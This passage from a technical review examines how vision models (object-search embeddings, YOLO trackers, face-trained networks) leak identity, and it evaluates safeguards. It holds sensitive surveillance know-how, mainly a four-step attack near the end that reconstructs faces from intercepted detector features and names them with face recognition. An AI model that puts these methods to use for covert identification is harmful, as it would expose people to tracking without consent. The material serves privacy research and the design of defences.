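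Nguyen and colleagues report only mAP, but someone following a suspect may need only the first result to be right. *DiffReID* tests re-ID models on Market-1501 that were trained on other datasets. Their rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the first result is right, is 20 to 30 points higher than their mAP. If the object-search model follows the same pattern, its rank-1 accuracy is considerably higher than its mAP of 23.5.

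### Clothing or body

To find out what the matches depend on, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the CUHK03 test showing only part of each person in both the queries and the gallery. Upper clothing alone scored 25.6, about three quarters of the 33.8 for the whole person. Bags alone scored 18.5, and a crop from the middle of the body scored 13.0. If the bag test covered only people with a visible bag, it had fewer candidates and was somewhat easier. Nguyen and colleagues say the middle crop removed 40% of the height from the top and 57.5% from the bottom. That would leave a strip only a few pixels high, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

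Faces contribute little to re-ID at this resolution, even in models trained to recognize people. In *How important are faces for person re-identification?*, Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) blurred every face that a detector found in five re-ID datasets, and tested six re-ID models before and after. Average mAP fell from 58.07 to 56.68, and recovered to 57.44 when they retrained the models on blurred pictures. (The individual scores in the paper average about 53 and 52 instead, but the fall is nearly the same.) The strongest model lost 0.4 points on Market-1501, and a further 0.3 when they painted the faces black instead of blurring them.

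The face detector missed about a tenth of the faces on Market-1501, leaving them visible. Even so, the result undermines the common privacy measure of blurring faces before storing footage. Blurring makes face recognition harder but leaves almost everything a re-ID model uses.

Clothing stops being a good cue when people change it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Matching*, tested a re-ID system that uses a language model to compare the query with the five best candidates from an ordinary re-ID model. It scored 92.5 mAP on Market-1501 and 85.6 on CUHK03, but 46.2 on PRCC and 78.8 on VC-Clothes, two benchmarks whose subjects change clothes. CLIP may be especially vulnerable, since *Not All Starting Points Are Equal* (2025) describes earlier attempts to correct its image encoder's over-reliance on clothing.

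Nguyen and colleagues did not test their models on people who had changed clothes, or hide the clothing and match people by what remained. The gap between 25.6 for upper clothing and 33.8 for the whole person could therefore come from body shape, trousers, shoes or hair. Their evidence is strong for following someone through a building in one afternoon, but weak for recognizing a visitor who returns the next day in a different coat. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that European law would count such matching as biometric identification, partly because clothes are neither permanent nor unique.

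### Keeping people out of the index

Nguyen and colleagues tested two safeguards. The simpler one, index exclusion, works at the third step of the search. If the detector labels an object "person", the system discards its embedding, so a later query for that person finds nothing.

In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, a detector called Grounding DINO found and labelled the objects, and a second model, SAM, outlined them. A person whom the detector missed never entered the index either. The safeguard failed when the detector found a person but labelled them as something else, because that person's embedding then stayed searchable. An object mislabelled as a person became impossible to find. Research on pedestrian detection has found that accuracy varies with skin tone, age and gender, so the people who remain searchable might come disproportionately from certain groups. The researchers raised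 this risk but did not measure it.

Leaving pictures of people out of a search index does not change the embedding network, and its features still distinguish people. Anyone who copies the network can embed pictures of people and build a new index, with the same accuracy as before. The exclusion restricts what users of one search service can do.

### Training the embeddings to confuse people

The other safeguard, confusion loss, changes the network itself. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever two pictures of people have similar embeddings:

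L = L_MS + λ L_conf

L_conf = (1/γ) log(1 + Σ_{(i,j)∈P_f} e^{γ(sᵢⱼ − m_f)})

Here P_f contains every pair of pictures of people in the batch whose similarity is above the margin m_f. The constant γ sets how strongly the most similar pairs dominate the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary object search. The formula covers pictures of different people as well as pictures of the same person. Only pushing apart pictures of the same person helps hide who they are, because a query then no longer lands near other pictures of that person.

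This safeguard requires training on pictures of people, so a developer who collects no such pictures cannot use it. Nguyen and colleagues started from the published CLIP weights and trained for only one epoch (one pass through the data), because longer training again made the model better at matching people.

| Safeguard | YouTube-VIS, people | YouTube-VIS, other objects | OVIS, people | OVIS, other objects | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
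|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 89.9 | 66.9 | 63.5 | 33.8 | 23.5 |
| Index exclusion | 4.4 | 89.0 | 0.8 | 63.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Confusion loss | 10.6 | 82.8 | 7.7 | 51.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.7 | 82.0 | 0.1 | 51.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Index exclusion alone removed most of the ability to search for people and barely affected other searches. Adding confusion loss brought the YouTube-VIS score for people down to 1.7, but also lowered the score for other objects to 82.0 mAP. The model kept 91% of its original score for other objects, although the abstract describes the result as maintaining 82% of retrieval performance. On OVIS it kept 81%. Some of this loss may come from training the model with safeguards for fewer than the 15 epochs used for the model without them.

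The protection was weaker for partial pictures. With confusion loss, matching on CUHK03 scored 0.6 for the whole person, but 6.1 for the body crop, 4.1 for bags and 3.0 for upper clothing. These scores are still well below the unprotected model's. Index exclusion may not help here, because it would not remove a rucksack that the detector labels "bag". Finding a particular bag is also a legitimate use of the tool, and often means finding its owner.

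An attacker could probably do better than these scores suggest. Nguyen and colleagues compared the protected embeddings only by distance. They did not train a new probe on them, which is the test that exposed weak censoring in Chen and colleagues' work on motion recordings. Pushing two embeddings of the same person apart does not necessarily erase the information that links them.

### Why a model trained on objects can match people

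Nguyen and colleagues call their result overlearning. The term fits loosely, because their models were trained to tell individual objects apart and then did the same with a new kind of object. This carryover is less surprising than a gender classifier's ability to identify individuals.

Other research supports this explanation. In *Generalizable Object Re-Identification via Visual In-Context Prompting*, Huang and Liu (2025) tested DINOv2, a general image encoder, on PetFace, a collection of pet photographs. Without further training, it scored 6.5 mAP at finding the same animal again. After they fine-tuned it with a triplet loss to tell individuals apart in five kinds of pet, it scored 48.2 on the other eight, not far below the 57.7 of a model trained on all 13. On their own set of shopping photographs, fine-tuning on seven categories raised the score on the other 27 from 34.1 to 50.3.

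The improvement does not always transfer. On CUTE, a small set of objects photographed in a laboratory, the same fine-tuning raised the score only from 80.5 to 80.9, and two other losses that reward separating individuals lowered it to about 78. But the PetFace result is hard to explain without the training objective, because the starting network was the same and the fine-tuning had not included the kinds of animals tested.

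This limits how far the object-search results apply to a visitor counter. They show that a developer cannot rule out re-identification just because the training data contains no people, at least when the training rewards telling individual objects apart. A person detector, by contrast, is trained on many pictures of people, but the correct answer is the same for all of them.

To separate the two factors, an experiment could train one network to name the category of the YouTube-VIS objects and another to tell the objects apart, then compare how well each matches people. The closest comparison Nguyen and colleagues provide is CLIP's score on Market-1501, which was 14.7 before fine-tuning and 23.5 after. CLIP is an imperfect stand-in for a detector, though, because matching pictures to captions trains it to distinguish a person in a red coat from one in a blue coat.

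## Person detectors whose own features are reused to track individuals

Since April 2025, Ultralytics' tracking software has been able to re-identify people it has briefly lost by using features from its YOLO detector, without a separate identity model. According to Ultralytics' *Multi-object Tracking Datasets Overview*, the tracker needs no training data of its own, so the features come from a model trained only to detect.

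### How the tracker restores a lost ID

The tracker predicts where each person's box will be in the next frame and matches new detections to these predictions by overlap. If a visitor walks behind a pillar, the prediction drifts, and she may get a new ID when she reappears. A count of IDs would then include her twice.

Ultralytics added an appearance check in version 8.3.114. It is off by default. An operator can turn it on with one line in a settings file, and the option "model: auto" makes the software use the detector's own features where it can. A tutorial by the developer who contributed the code, *efficient reidentification in ultralytics*, takes these features from the maps that feed the detector's head. In the Ultralytics code, the check has six steps:

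1. Each detection gets a feature vector. The tracker also keeps a vector for every current or recently lost track.
2. The code computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1, and turns it into an appearance distance d = (1 − cos)/2.
3. It sets d to 1, the maximum, if d exceeds 1 − a, where a is the appearance threshold.
4. It also sets d to 1 if the new box overlaps the predicted one by less than the proximity threshold p. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
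5. The cost of matching a detection to a track is the smaller of d and 1 − IoU. The tracker pairs detections with tracks so that the total cost is low, and rejects any pair above a limit.
6. If a detection matches a lost track, the person gets the old ID back. The new stored vector is 90% the old one and 10% the new detection's.

Suppose Anna, who has ID 7, walks behind a pillar. Her stored vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). She and Ben, a newcomer, then come out near the predicted box. The thresholds are a = 0.8 and p = 0.3, and the cost limit is 0.8. These numbers are invented, and real vectors are much longer.

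| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| New feature vector | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Cosine similarity to ID 7 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Appearance distance d | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| d after the thresholds | 0.02 | 1 |
| Overlap with the predicted box | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 − IoU | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Final cost | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Position alone would give ID 7 to Ben, whose box is closer to the prediction, but the appearance check gives it to Anna. If she came out further from the prediction, with an overlap of only 0.1, the proximity threshold would raise her appearance distance to 1. Her cost would then be 0.9, and Ben would get ID 7 even though Anna's features matched almost perfectly.

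Because the code halves the cosine distance, an appearance threshold of a = 0.8 accepts any cosine similarity of at least 0.6. The tutorial's author settled on a = 0.3, which accepts anything down to −0.4 and so rules out very little. The author also replaced the overlap rule with a limit on how far the person had moved, though the released version kept the overlap rule. Lost tracks were kept for 300 frames instead of the usual 30, which at 30 frames a second is ten seconds instead of one.

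The stored vector also changes quickly. After 22 matched frames, or about a second of video, the frames before them account for less than 10% of it. Brunner, Oczak and colleagues (2026) write in *BMCTrack-d* that, because of this constant updating, such trackers can usually re-identify individuals only over short gaps.

### How accurate the tracking is

Two scores could show how much the detector's features help. One is the number of identity switches, which is how often a tracker changes a person's ID. The other, IDF1, pairs tracks with people one to one, then divides twice the number of correctly labelled boxes by the total number of true and predicted boxes.

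Ultralytics gives neither score for the detector's own features. It recommends them to users who need some re-ID with little loss of speed, and offers separate re-ID networks with 2.8 to 32.7 million parameters. The tutorial compares videos with and without the appearance check, and its author reports better recovery with the check after people disappear from view. No published test appears to compare the detector's features, a dedicated re-ID network and motion alone in the same tracker.

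Ultralytics' *Track Objects with ByteTrack, BoT-SORT, and TrackTrack* reports that ByteTrack, which uses motion but not appearance, assigned 32 IDs in a 62-frame clip of about 30 pedestrians. That total is nearly right, but it would be the same if two people had swapped IDs halfway through.

The nearest comparison of features is in *Identity-Centric Video Summarization via Hierarchical Fusion* (2026), in which Mirjalili, Alegre Gutiérrez and colleagues tracked 39 people in five videos. Their older system combined features from intermediate YOLO layers with face features and body keypoints. The newer one used a dedicated re-ID network, a different face model and 3D body shape. They tested both sets of features with two ways of linking detections into tracks.

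| Linking method | Features including YOLO layers | Newer features |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering all detections | 30 switches, IDF1 97.00 | 9 switches, IDF1 97.22 |
| Starting from clear faces | 2 switches, IDF1 96.33 | 0 switches, IDF1 97.51 |

Mirjalili and colleagues partly blame the YOLO layers for the 30 switches because, they say, these layers do not preserve identity. But they changed the face and body features at the same time, so the fall from 30 to 9 doesn't isolate the effect of the YOLO layers. Changing the linking method while keeping the old features reduced the switches even more, to two. Faces were also visible in 84% of detections, so tracking depended less on the other features.

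Tracking scores are a poor measure of identity information, because a tracker could score well using position even if its features contained very little identity information. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026) tracked vehicles filmed from drones and trained appearance features to separate individual vehicles. Box overlap alone gave 179 identity switches and an IDF1 of 37.70. Appearance alone did slightly worse, with 224 switches and an IDF1 of 37.35. The best combination of overlap, motion and appearance gave 172 switches and an IDF1 of 37.87, but Chou and colleagues chose its weights using the test videos.

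Appearance matching can also make tracking worse. Brunner and colleagues tested two trackers that Ultralytics offers, BoT-SORT and TrackTrack, on videos of pigs. They measured association accuracy, or how consistently a tracker keeps the same ID on the same animal. Adding appearance matching lowered BoT-SORT's score from 65.3 to 58.5 and raised TrackTrack's from 66.9 to 69.7.

### Whether detection and re-ID conflict

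Chou and colleagues argue that detection training pushes all objects of a class towards similar features, which leaves individuals too alike to tell apart. They did not measure this in their detector. They added small layers to it and trained the whole network with an identity loss alongside the detection loss.

In *Id-Free Person Similarity Learning*, Shuai, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on photographs labelled only with boxes around people, then compared its features directly on CUHK-SYSU, the test that Loesch and colleagues used. The detector scored 14.3 mAP with its own boxes and 17.0 with hand-drawn ones. Detection training had made the features worse for matching people, since the network had scored 28.0 with hand-drawn boxes before that training, when it had weights from a general image classifier.

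Both versions perform far better than chance, though Shuai and colleagues say they perform "abysmally". The dataset has about 5.5 labelled people per image, so a gallery of 100 images contains roughly 550 candidates. Even if five of them showed the right person, a random guess would be correct 0.9% of the time. The detector's first result was correct 12.5% of the time.

These figures also look low compared with the 62.9 to 76.7 mAP that Loesch and colleagues obtained by training a re-ID branch on fixed detector layers. The two teams used different networks, so the comparison is rough. Still, the gap suggests that detection training leaves a good deal of identity information in the features, but in a form that a simple measure of distance between them, which the YOLO tracker relies on, mostly fails to detect.

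How much identity information a re-ID branch can recover may depend on where it splits from the detector. On PRW, a harder set of outdoor images, Loesch and colleagues' model scored 25.2 mAP when the branch shared only the detector's early layers. Sharing one more block of layers lowered the score to 22.5, and sharing two more lowered it to 12.3. On CUHK-SYSU, all three versions scored between 76.4 and 79.4. Some of the drop on PRW may have occurred because each extra shared block left the branch with one fewer block of its own to train. Sharing layers with a detector isn't always a handicap, since a fully separate re-ID network of comparable design scored only 13.3 on PRW.

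Networks trained on both detection and re-ID with identity labels can do well at re-ID. Norm-aware embedding (2020) reduces the conflict between the two tasks by using a feature vector's length to separate people from background and its direction to separate people from each other. Shuai and colleagues list its score on CUHK-SYSU as 91.5 mAP. According to *Does Appearance Help?* (2026), separate networks are still the most accurate. A joint network is faster but needs a careful balance between the two losses, according to the same paper.

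Joint networks, which learn detection and re-ID together, also differ widely in how well they separate people. *Beyond the Survey* (2026) compares them by the average similarity between the features of different people, where lower is better. FairMOT did well on this measure and TraDeS did poorly. The measure is incomplete, though, because features that changed at random from frame to frame would also score well.

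### Learning to tell people apart from boxes alone

Shuai and colleagues then showed that a network can learn re-ID from the same box labels if its loss changes. They assumed that every person in their photographs was a different individual. For each photograph, they made two altered versions, for example by zooming, mirroring or blurring. The new loss rewards the network for giving the same person similar features in both versions and different people dissimilar ones. For a person's feature vector v, the matching vector p from the other version and the vectors n of other people, it is

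ℓ = −log [ e^(v·p/τ) / (e^(v·p/τ) + Σₙ e^(v·n/τ)) ]

The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes the loss sensitive to small differences in similarity. With a single stranger, the loss is 0.69 if v is equally similar to the stranger and to its true match, but only 0.003 if the similarities are 0.5 for the stranger and 0.9 for the match.

With this loss added to the detection loss, the network scored 76.5 mAP on CUHK-SYSU. Altered photographs cannot show a person turning round or changing posture, so Shuai and colleagues then used 150,000 unlabelled videos. The network grouped its detections in each video by feature similarity, and the researchers treated each group as one person. Training on these groups raised the score to 82.5, compared with 92.7 for a network trained on CUHK-SYSU's own identity labels.

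The features also helped with tracking. On the MOT17 pedestrian videos, a version trained only on boxes in photographs had 372 identity switches and an IDF1 of 70.9. FairMOT, trained on the same photographs and linking detections by the same method, had 813 switches and an IDF1 of 63.2. Shuai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to better re-ID features, although their model's overall tracking accuracy, which also counts missed and false detections, was higher too.

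A developer could therefore truthfully say that nobody labelled identities in the training data, while distributing a model that re-identifies people well. This model learned from the same boxes as the one that scored 14.3, so the difference between them is the loss.

### From a few seconds to the following week

Restoring ID 7 is much easier than recognizing Anna on a later visit. Choosing among three people near a pillar requires about 1.6 bits of information, compared with 9.1 bits for 550 candidates. Shuai and colleagues also note that people's appearance changes little between frames, and that few people in the MOT17 videos disappear for more than ten seconds.

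Even dedicated re-ID features can fail over short absences when people look alike. Siv, Mancas and Gosselin (2026), in *Persistent Identity in Person Tracking*, used such features to keep a longer-lasting record of each player in six sports clips. Players disappeared for at least a second and then returned in 69 cases. In the two seconds after a return, the system gave players their earlier label 18% of the time on average, or 20% with a different matching rule. Matching uniforms probably made this test unusually hard.

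A tracker can also keep a consistent ID for a person without naming them correctly. Siv and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled pictures from a fifth of the frames in a crowded video with 702 people. The system reached an IDF1 of 96.8%, but gave the correct name in 90.7% of cases. In most of the other cases, it gave no name.

The YOLO feature is evidence that a detector's features can help separate a few people over seconds in one scene, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. To link Anna's visits a week apart, an operator would have to keep her feature vector after the tracker deleted her track, and compare it with new visitors' vectors without the proximity rule. Judging by Shuai and colleagues' 14.3 mAP, comparing raw features this way would usually fail among hundreds of visitors, even if Anna wore the same coat. An operator with labelled pictures could train a re-ID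 branch on the detector, as Loesch and colleagues did, and would probably do much better.

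## Networks trained to detect faces compared with networks trained to recognize them

Detection training made Shuai and colleagues' features worse for matching people, but that training changed both the labels and the pictures, so either could be the cause. Psychologists who study human face perception have isolated the effect of labels by training copies of one network on the same faces with different labels. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to identify faces reproduced several well-known peculiarities of human face recognition, while networks trained to recognize objects did not, even when they had also learned to detect faces.

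This is the main evidence that learning to detect faces does not produce good features for telling them apart. But it concerns how a network arranges faces, and is much weaker evidence about how much identity information the features contain.

### The same faces with different labels

Most of these experiments use VGG16, an older image network with 16 layers of weights. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five copies of it on pictures from a single collection:

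| Network | Labels for faces | Labels for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification | One per person | No objects shown |
| Object categorization | No face pictures added | One per category |
| Object categorization and face detection | "Face" for everybody | One per category |
| Face identification and object detection | One per person | "Object" for everything |
| Dual task | One per person | One per category |

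The network that learns one "face" label for everybody is the closest to a person detector, although it labels whole pictures and draws no boxes. It is trained on every face that the identification network is trained on, so if it is bad at telling people apart, the reason cannot be too little experience with faces. Dobs and colleagues also matched the amount of face experience between networks.

Researchers tested the networks for effects that psychologists have long observed in people. In the inversion effect, people recognize upside-down faces much less accurately than upright ones, and the loss is larger than for most other objects. In the other-race effect, people recognize faces less accurately when they are from races they have seen less of. People also perceive some faces as more alike than others in a characteristic pattern, which researchers can compare with the distances between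 a network's features. All these effects appeared in the networks trained to recognize faces, but not in those trained on objects, whether or not that training included face detection.

The effects are not specific to faces. A network that Dobs and colleagues trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars, and networks trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones. Practice at telling similar things apart seems to matter more than what the things are. Research on people suggests the same. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) cites earlier work in which people got better at recognizing faces of another age group only if they had to tell the individuals apart, rather than just see them.

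### What a missing effect can mean

A network can lack an inversion effect and still contain a great deal of identity information. For example, a program could match photographs by the distance between their raw pixels. Turning both photographs upside down rearranges their pixels in the same way, so the distance and the program's accuracy stay the same. The program has no inversion effect, even though the pixels contain everything the photograph can reveal about the face.

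A network can also lack these effects because it is weak. Guy and colleagues trained 1,224 VGG16 networks to identify White adults, varying the number of people and of pictures per person, then tested them on pairs of pictures of new people. Their score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a random pair showing one person gets a higher similarity than a random pair showing two people, so guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained on fewer than ten pictures scored only 0.016 higher on White faces than on Asian ones, too little to distinguish from zero. For networks trained on 10,000 pictures or more, the gap was 0.175. All the networks had learned from identity labels, but the other-race effect appeared only with more training pictures.

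The inversion effect grew similarly, as accuracy on upright faces rose with training while accuracy on upside-down faces levelled off early. A network that performs near chance on upright faces can't do much worse on upside-down ones.

Conversely, a network can show an inversion effect without having learned to identify anyone. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer to tell faces from objects. All five classified more than 97% of new pictures correctly. Turning faces upside down lowered their accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, but none did worse on upside-down objects. This effect was on detecting faces, so it does not contradict the findings of Dobs and colleagues about recognition. But it means that the inversion effect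 is a poor test for identity information unless the task is to identify people.

### How well object-trained networks identify faces

Accuracy at identifying people is more direct evidence. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues found in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022) that networks trained on objects did poorly at face recognition compared with networks trained on faces. Features learned for faces were also less useful for objects. A network trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems for faces and objects. This separation would have been less likely if general object features were enough to tell faces apart well.

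Kar, Kanwisher and Dobs (2023), in *Deep neural networks optimized for both face detection and face discrimination*, used 200 pictures of faces to compare how well networks and people could choose which face matched a target. With features from the second-to-last layer, the VGG16 trained on face identity was significantly more accurate than the one trained on objects and about as accurate as people.

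Zhao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about object-trained networks. After retraining only the last layer to identify 1,000 people, they concluded that identity recognition can emerge without earlier training on faces. The two conclusions are compatible, because a network can support face recognition and still be much worse at it than one trained to recognize faces.

Retraining the last layer also helped the object networks considerably. In VGG16, that layer receives 4,096 numbers, so naming 1,000 people takes about 4.1 million trainable weights, compared with 8,192 for choosing between "face" and "object". The retrained layer is a probe that can name only the people it was trained on, and adding another person would require new labelled pictures.

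The networks' training images may have included faces. Zhao and colleagues write that all human faces are blurred in ImageNet, the collection used to train their first set of networks. But ImageNet's organisers announced the blurred version only in 2021, and the standard VGG weights are older. Gupta and Dobs note that many pictures in their object categories contain faces.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues had assistants remove pictures of people from a smaller collection and trained new networks on the rest. These networks also learned to detect faces, but they misclassified between 11% and 41% of ordinary objects as faces, compared with 5% to 7% for the ImageNet networks. This hardly matters for a visitor counter, because its detector was trained on thousands of people.

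### Comparisons with the brain

Three teams trained networks with a single "face" class and compared them with brain recordings. Their results provide little evidence about whether such a network can tell people apart.

Gupta and Dobs studied why people see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They used 96 pictures: 32 of real faces, 32 of objects that look like faces and 32 of similar ordinary objects. For each network, they measured how different its features were for each of the 4,560 pairs of pictures, then correlated these values with the differences in 22 people's brain responses to the same pairs. The correlation peaked at 0.14 for the network trained only on object categories, 0.13 for the one that also learned to detect faces and 0.08 for the one trained to identify people. The identification network therefore matched the brain responses least well on these pictures, most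 of which were not of real faces.

Similarly, Kar and colleagues found that their object-trained network was worse than their identity-trained one at matching faces but better at predicting the responses of 120 recording sites in the brains of two macaques. They also compared two networks that had learned to separate faces from objects. One was trained with a label for each person and a single "object" label, and the other with a single "face" label and a label for each kind of object. In preliminary results, the first network's advantage in predicting a site's responses tended to be larger at sites that responded more selectively to faces. The correlation was 0.27, so selectivity accounted for only about 7% of the variation in that advantage.

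*Temporal dynamics of face recognition* (Abdelhedi, Bakhtiari and Jerbi, 2024) compared a different network design, FaceNet, with brain recordings from 16 people looking at faces. The network trained on face recognition matched the recordings best. Networks trained on objects, or on objects plus a single class for human faces, matched them about as well as an untrained network. Adding the face class evidently did little to make the features resemble the brain's response to faces.

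The disagreement over which training best matches the brain may come from differences in the pictures, network designs or brain recordings. A match with the brain is a poor substitute for an identity test, so the behavioural tests by Dobs and colleagues remain the most relevant evidence on networks with one "face" class.

### Why detection training could discard identity

Detecting a face takes much less detail than recognizing one. Gupta and Dobs covered parts of face-like objects to find which pixels affected each network's answer. In the network with a single "face" class, the mouth region scored 0.65 for the answer "face" and 0.30 for "object", on a scale from 0 to 1. The eye region scored almost the same for both, at 0.52 and 0.50. The network seems to rely heavily on a mouth-like shape in roughly the right place, which every person's face has.

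The training loss explains why the network has no incentive to learn more. Suppose the last layer turns a picture into features z, and the network computes the probability of a face as p = σ(w·z + b). The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b are learned weights. For a picture of a face, the loss is L = −log p. Training lowers it by pushing the features in the direction

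−∂L/∂z = (1 − p) w

The detection loss pushes every face's features in the same direction, w. If p is 0.99 for Anna's picture and 0.60 for Ben's, the push is 0.01w for Anna and 0.40w for Ben. The loss does not push Anna's features away from Ben's. Identity training uses a separate weight vector for each person, so it pushes Anna's features towards her vector and away from Ben's vector.

This push does not remove differences at right angles to w. But developers usually add a small penalty on large weights, which also tends to keep features small. To see the effect, suppose training could choose each picture's features freely and had to pay a penalty proportional to their squared length. For n pictures of faces with features zᵢ and average z̄,

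(1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖² = ‖z̄‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Moving every face to the average z̄ removes the last term, which measures how much the faces differ. The move cannot raise the average detection loss, because −log p is convex in z, so the loss at the average is never more than the average of the losses. Any difference between faces therefore adds to the penalty without improving detection, and the total loss is lowest when all faces have the same features.

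Real classifiers can come close to this. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues long after a classifier stops making mistakes on its training pictures. In the last layer, variation within each class shrinks towards zero relative to the distances between class averages. The averages also spread out evenly, so that any two, measured from their common centre, have a cosine similarity of −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes.

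The effect on identity then depends on the labels. If "face" is one class, collapse pulls pictures of Anna and Ben together. If each person is a class, it pulls Anna's pictures together and moves them away from everyone else's, which recognition requires.

### What collapse predicts at each layer

Neural collapse describes the last layer. Features in earlier layers can vary much more within a class, because those layers still have to pass on details that later ones combine into an answer. Identity should therefore be hardest to extract near the output of a network that has learned a single "face" class, whereas in a network trained to recognize identities it should become easier to extract with depth.

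The results so far only partly fit this. Loesch and colleagues' re-ID branch did worse on PRW when it split from the detector later, but its score on CUHK-SYSU hardly changed. In Schwartz and colleagues' expression network, identity was easier to extract from deeper layers, but that network had to tell expressions apart, which requires more facial detail than detection does.

Gupta and Dobs offer an indirect check for collapse, which should leave real faces bunched together and far from everything else. They measured how closely each layer matched a pattern in which real faces stand apart from both ordinary and face-like objects. The correlation peaked at 0.32 in the network with one "face" class and at 0.58 in the identification network, the reverse of what one might expect. However, the network with one "face" class had also learned to separate many kinds of objects, and large distances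 between objects would lower its correlation even if the faces were tightly bunched.

A working person detector should collapse less than a classifier with a "face" class. Its head has to predict where each person's edges are, so the features for a child and a tall adult have to differ. Detectors also keep making mistakes on small or half-hidden people in their training pictures, so they may never reach the stage at which collapse begins. Even if features do collapse on the training pictures, those for pictures of new people may not fall at the same point.

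### What a probe could recover

Matching faces by distance gets worse when a network shrinks the differences between people more than it shrinks differences in pose or lighting. If it shrank all of these differences equally, even to a hundredth of their size, each face would keep the same nearest neighbor and matching would work as well as before.

Suppose a detector's features consist of two numbers, one that depends on lighting and one that depends on the person:

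| Picture | Features | Distance from Anna on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Anna on Monday | (0.9, 0.1) | – |
| Anna on Tuesday | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.80 |
| Ben on Tuesday | (0.8, −0.1) | 0.22 |

Matching by distance picks Ben because the lighting in his picture is closer to Monday's. A probe trained on labelled pictures of both people can learn to ignore the first number and use the sign of the second, which gives the right answer every time. The features therefore contain enough information to tell Anna from Ben, but matching by distance doesn't extract it.

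Rounding can erase differences that have only been shrunk. If a camera stores each feature as an eight-bit number between −10 and 10, the possible values are about 0.08 apart. The difference of 0.2 between Anna and Ben would remain, but a difference of 0.01 would usually disappear.

The difference between matching by distance and training a probe explains why most of the results differ from the cases in which researchers did find identity. Shuai and colleagues got low scores by comparing distances, while Loesch and colleagues and Song and Shmatikov trained on labelled pictures of people. The findings of Dobs and colleagues are good evidence that a detector's features will not work as a ready-made face recognition system, but weak evidence that an employer with labelled photographs of eight night-shift workers would fail to tell them apart.

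Researchers could use the networks that Gupta and Dobs trained to test directly whether learning to treat all faces alike makes identity harder to extract. They could freeze the network with one "face" class and the one trained only on object categories, then train the same linear probe on each layer of both to identify a new group of people. If the probe did worse on the network with the "face" class, then learning to treat all faces alike had made identity harder to extract. If it did equally well on both, the single label had made identity neither harder nor easier to extract.

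## Reconstructing faces from a detector's internal features

Feature inversion turns a detector's features back into a picture, which an attacker can search with ordinary face recognition software. Unlike a probe that names people, it doesn't need labelled features for each of them. Azizian and Bajić tested it on the YOLOv5m detector with a gallery of 1,680 people. Even after training a defence against reconstruction, they reported only that face recognition accuracy was below 21%, compared with 0.06% for random guessing.

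Their result is strong evidence that a detector's early features can identify people in close-up photographs. The evidence for late features is much thinner.

### When features leave the camera

In split computing, a camera runs a network's first layers and a server runs the rest. This suits cheap cameras because the first layers can be small. The part of YOLOv5m that Azizian and Bajić put on the camera has 723,168 weights, 3.4% of the total. Whoever runs the server, breaks into it or intercepts the traffic gets the features of every frame. Yet people often consider the image protected because it never leaves the device, as Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*.

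Perera and colleagues also consider inversion useful. A guard who receives an alert from the detector could reconstruct the picture to check it, so an operator can obtain pictures even without receiving video.

A counting camera that runs the whole detector on the device and sends only totals does not expose its features this way. To get them, an attacker would have to break into the camera, and could then usually take the video instead.

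### From features to a name

The attack has four steps:

1. Run many pictures through the camera's part of the network and store each picture with its features.
2. Train a decoder, a network that turns features into a picture, to make its output as close as possible to the original.
3. Apply the decoder to intercepted features.
4. Give the reconstructed face to a face recognition model, which looks for the closest match in a gallery of ordinary photographs.

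*Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) argues that the last step can be a more serious threat than the reconstruction itself, because it attaches a name to the face. The pictures in the first step can show anyone or anything, so the attacker doesn't need features labelled with the target's name. One photograph of the target is enough for the gallery.

A decoder can learn to reconstruct images from features with few training pairs. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) built a decoder around Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, to invert features from the last stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A second classifier recognized the right object category in 36.8% of the reconstructions when the decoder was trained on 4,096 pairs, and in 27.7% when it was trained on 128.

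### The test on YOLOv5m

Azizian and Bajić split YOLOv5m at layer 5, just before the network branches. A deeper split would have required the camera to run more layers and send several sets of features. They trained the decoder on everyday photographs from COCO, the dataset used to train the detector.

Azizian and Bajić then tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They put one photograph of each person in a gallery and used the other 7,484, which came from the 1,680 people with at least two photographs, as queries. They reconstructed each query from its features and used MagFace, a face recognition model, to find the closest gallery photograph. In a second test, they checked whether a plate-reading network could read the number plates in reconstructed pictures of cars.

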